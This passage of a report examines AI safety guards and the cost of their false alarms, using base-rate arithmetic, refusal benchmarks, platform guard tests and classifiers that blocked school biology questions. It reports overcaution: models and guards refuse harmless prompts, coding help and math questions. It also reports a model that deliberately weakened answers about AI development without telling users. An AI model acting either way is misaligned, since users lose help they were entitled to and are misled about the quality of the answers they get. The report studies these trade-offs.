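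A defence can also make a model worse at its work without making it refuse anything. Jia and colleagues retested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that retrain a model to ignore planted instructions. On seven ordinary language tasks, including summarizing and spam detection, the original Llama model scored 0.65 out of 1, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. The developers had reported no loss of quality because the original and retrained models beat a much older model about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared the retrained models directly with the original, the StruQ version gave the better answer 21.6% of the time and the SecAlign version 36.4%, where equal quality would have meant about 50%.

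### A hundred attacks in ten million requests

Even an accurate guard raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that an operator receives ten million requests, that 100 of them are attacks and that the guard catches 95. If the guard also flags 0.05% of the harmless requests, it raises about 5,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are real attacks is then

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

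The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate and the number of attacks. In every case the guard catches 95% of the attacks.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flags that are real, with 100 attacks | Flags that are real, with 10,000 attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 1.9% | 66% |
| 0.38% | About 38,000 | 0.25% | 20% |

With 100 attacks, an operator who suspended every flagged account at the lower rate would punish more than 50 innocent people for each attacker. A single flag is therefore better grounds for a second check than for a penalty. For half of its flags to be correct, the guard could flag only 95 harmless requests, or about one in 105,000. Catching the five missed attacks as well would hardly change these figures.

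Both rates come from Anthropic's guards. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the guard caught, and the 0.38% leaves out harmless requests that the model would have refused without a guard, so neither is a pure false-positive rate.

False alarms are concentrated among people who work on certain subjects, who will see many of them, and most users will never see one. If false alarms were instead spread randomly across requests, a person who sent 1,000 harmless requests over a year would have a 39% chance of at least one at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and a 98% chance at 0.38%.

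### How researchers count needless refusals

Hard cases are so rare in random traffic that researchers usually write or collect them on purpose, as they did for XSTest and OR-Bench. They can use scores on such test sets to detect a training method that causes heavy over-refusal, as latent adversarial training did in Llama. But nearly every prompt in these sets is a hard case, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users are refused.

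Kang and colleagues built GuardSet-X, a larger test for guards, from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, such as finance, law and education. They extracted over 1,000 rules and had models with little or no safety training write examples that broke them. A model then rewrote each harmful example to keep the subject but comply with the rule. Attackers do the reverse when they disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. Some of the labels may be wrong because language models wrote both versions.

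On this test, the guards missed harmful text more often than they blocked harmless text. Llama Guard 3 caught 69.8% of the harmful examples about cybersecurity but only 7.5% of those about writing code. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none in finance and 1.8% in cybersecurity. A guard that flags so little in a field will raise few false alarms there, so an operator needs the catch rate to judge whether a low false-positive rate is good news. Kang and colleagues also found that newer guards in a series covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on the common ones.

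More recent models still differ greatly in how often they refuse. RefusalBench, a 2026 leaderboard from Applied Scientific, sorts prompts into harmless, borderline and dual-use (useful for both good and bad purposes) and reports each model's refusal rate.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0% | 1% | 18% |
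| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

Grok and Gemini refused nearly the same share of harmless prompts, but Grok refused almost five times as many of the dual-use ones, so greater caution doesn't always bring a matching rise in needless refusals. Claude refused every dual-use prompt and a third of the harmless ones. On the leaderboard, a higher refusal rate on dual-use prompts counts as better, but a scientist with a good reason for asking might disagree. Refusing a plainly worded prompt is also weak evidence that a model can resist a jailbreak, as FAR.AI's cheap success against the later Grok 4.5 suggests.

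The choice of harmless prompts can change the measured refusal rate more than a hundredfold. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of RefusalBench's harmless prompts, but 0.23% of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's own test. Both numbers could be accurate, because the two tests define "harmless" differently.

### Who gets blocked

Stricter guards inconvenience programmers, among others. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compared the guards built into three unnamed cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. It ran the same language model on every platform, set each guard to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. The table shows what the guards blocked when checking prompts.

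| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Code reviews among them | Mathematics questions among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) | 25 | 95 |

Code review was the only kind of harmless request that all three guards blocked. Unit 42 suspects that the guards reacted to words or formats that also appear in malicious programs. One blocked prompt contained an ordinary script for charting a model's data. On the third platform, though, nearly three quarters of the false alarms were math questions, which have no obvious connection with harm.

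The second platform caught 47 more jailbreaks than the first and blocked only five more harmless prompts. The third blocked 125 more harmless prompts than the second but caught only two more jailbreaks, a difference that could be due to chance. These are three different guards, so the comparison reflects their quality as well as their strictness. The third platform might also have blocked fewer harmless prompts at milder settings.

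Some recent guards have been worse for biologists and their students. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for high-risk subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. In an informal test published under the name seconds0, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions (36%) from the MMLU benchmark. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered all 120.

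The rates are imprecise because the test had only 15 questions per subject, but a guard that blocked few biology questions would be very unlikely to block 15 in a row. School biology triggered the guard more often than virology did, even though virology is closer to biological weapons. That suggests a poorly drawn boundary more than deliberate caution. Anthropic has since changed the classifiers, so the test describes the product at launch.

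The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes two stranger cases: a session that the guard stopped although the user had typed only a greeting, and a bug report about a refusal to edit a security architect's résumé. The headline misstates the figure, which covers sessions in which the classifier triggered for any reason. Tech Jacks Solutions correctly reports that, by Anthropic's early count, which nobody had independently checked, the classifier triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

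A guard's flag rate also looks worse per session than per request. If each session contains 100 requests and a guard flags 0.05% of requests at random, it will interrupt about 4.9% of sessions, which is nearly a hundred times the per-request rate. A developer can therefore make the same guard sound stricter or more lenient by changing the unit.

Security researchers have a different problem, because developers block some of their harmless work on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers therefore still block some harmless or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". The company counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block that use. The false-positive rate may therefore exclude refusals given to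 people who are testing a company's defences with its permission.

Anthropic has relaxed one restriction by letting Fable 5.1 search source code for weaknesses at every level of access. The company also reports that the new classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

Guards add delay and computing even when a request passes every check. The larger judge models in OpenAI's Guardrails took several seconds per check, and operators have to recover the cost of running extra models. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, at what the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

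Lost trust is harder to measure. Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms frustrate users, waste investigators' time and may lead an operator to abandon the guard. The strictest guard could then give less protection than a milder one that people tolerate. Attackers can also cause guards to block safe inputs, as Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* for guards that read both images and text.

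### Safe answers instead of refusals

A model can sometimes give partial help instead of refusing. OpenAI now scores its models on safe completion, meaning that the answer and any actions stay within the company's policies, whether or not the model refuses. Someone who asks about a poison might learn how it affects the body and what to do after exposure, but not how to make it. The model then doesn't need to guess whether the person means harm, because the same answer is safe either way. WaltzRL, the training system with an adviser, likewise revised answers instead of blocking them.

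A partial answer may leave out the detail a toxicologist needs, and the toxicologist may not notice the omission if the answer reads smoothly. Partial answers also don't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted texts, a risk that Glukhov and colleagues raised.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings. The company calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. If it is right, a better model can avoid the trade-off that a threshold imposes. OpenAI supports the claim with a chart of results on deliberately difficult conversations, with no rates in the text, so outsiders can't estimate how many harmless requests Astra refuses in ordinary use.

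OpenAI also ran these tests without the outside classifiers that protect the finished product, so the results cover only the model's own refusals and leave out any harmless requests the classifiers would block. *Path to Astra* reports that on OpenAI's separate set of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harmless requests in the chart may not resemble those of security professionals, so the two results together don't prove that security professionals get fewer refusals.

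Anthropic's recent models differ in how they balance blocking harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on tests of hacking-related requests to its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to most harmful requests while having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Mythos 5.1, in September, was more lenient. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

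The good result for harmless requests also comes from Anthropic's standard tests of Mythos 5.1, a version most people can't use. The public gets Fable 5.1, which has identical weights but stricter classifiers for subjects such as biology and hacking. Those classifiers may therefore block a biology teacher's harmless question that the model itself would answer. Ordinary users would learn more from how often the finished product, classifiers included, refuses harmless requests in each subject.

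A developer can reduce the need for a strict guard by making the model less dangerous. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes that model's weaker performance at hacking and risky biology partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. The classifiers can then be more lenient, because an attacker who gets past them gains less. However, the model may also lose useful knowledge, and counting refusals won't measure that loss.

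### A weaker model as a fallback

When Fable 5's classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic made these transfers visible to users on 11 June 2026. Developers who build on the model also receive a code that their software can read.

In the threshold rule, a fallback to a weaker model lowers F, the harm from a false alarm. If an honest user gets nine tenths of the value from the weaker model's answer, F falls to a tenth of what it was, and about ten times as many false alarms do the same total harm. Opus 4.8 answered every question in the seconds0 test, so a transfer to it would have given those users an answer. But when false alarms do less harm, developers are under less pressure to fix them.

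The loss in performance is small on some tasks and noticeable on others. R&D World (2026) collected scores for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. They scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test (80.0% and 80.3%), and exactly the same on a test of computer use. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%, while Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. If the two versions have the same weights, as their successors do, the 3.7-point difference roughly measures how much the safeguards lower Fable's score on that test, though some of it may be chance.

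These averages can't show how the guard affects people whose work often triggers it. FindSkill's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw the classifier trigger in about 8% of its benchmark runs, mostly on science-heavy tests. A scientist whose work often triggers it pays for the strongest model but regularly gets a weaker one. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, about 11 points below Fable, so an unnecessary transfer can matter a lot on a hard task.

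Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only if that model can't give much dangerous help. FindSkill cites tests in which Mythos 5 succeeded at developing attacks on software 78% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 40% of the time. The switch would deny an attacker much of the stronger model's advantage, but at 40% Opus 4.8 could still help do harm, so it has to refuse dangerous requests itself.

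According to FindSkill, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI. It did not tell users when it did this, although Anthropic disclosed the practice in its documentation. Honest users can appeal a refusal or try another product, but if they don't know an answer was weakened, they may trust it, or may come to doubt every disappointing answer the model gives.

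### Treating users differently

Verified access addresses the problem of attackers and legitimate users sending identical prompts by giving the operator information that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic relaxes Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for people and organizations that pass its Life Sciences Verification Program, and plans to do the same for hacking through a similar programme. If attackers are much rarer among verified scientists than among the public, the operator can justify answering a verified scientist's prompt while blocking the same prompt from the public.

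The people most likely to pass such a check work for established institutions. A student or amateur who looks for software flaws may have equally good intentions but no employer to vouch for them, and will continue to face false alarms. Verification also creates new risks for the operator, since an attacker may steal a verified account and a vetted employee may misuse one. A company can sometimes sell a narrow tool instead of opening the model to users. Anthropic's Claude Security, available to any Claude Enterprise customer, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan the customer's code and suggest repairs for people to review.

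Conversely, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. Applying a stricter guard only to these users, rather than to everyone, can prevent many false alarms. Suppose, in the earlier example, that flagged accounts send 10,000 of the ten million requests, including 50 of the 100 attacks. A very strict guard with a false-positive rate of 5% would raise about 500 false alarms if it covered only those accounts, and about 500,000 if it covered everybody.

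The 500 false alarms would fall on a small group of innocent people, though, and the model would refuse them repeatedly. Many of them might be security researchers or biologists whose ordinary work made their accounts look suspicious. An operator using such a system needs to give them a way to find out why the model has become stricter and to have the decision reversed.
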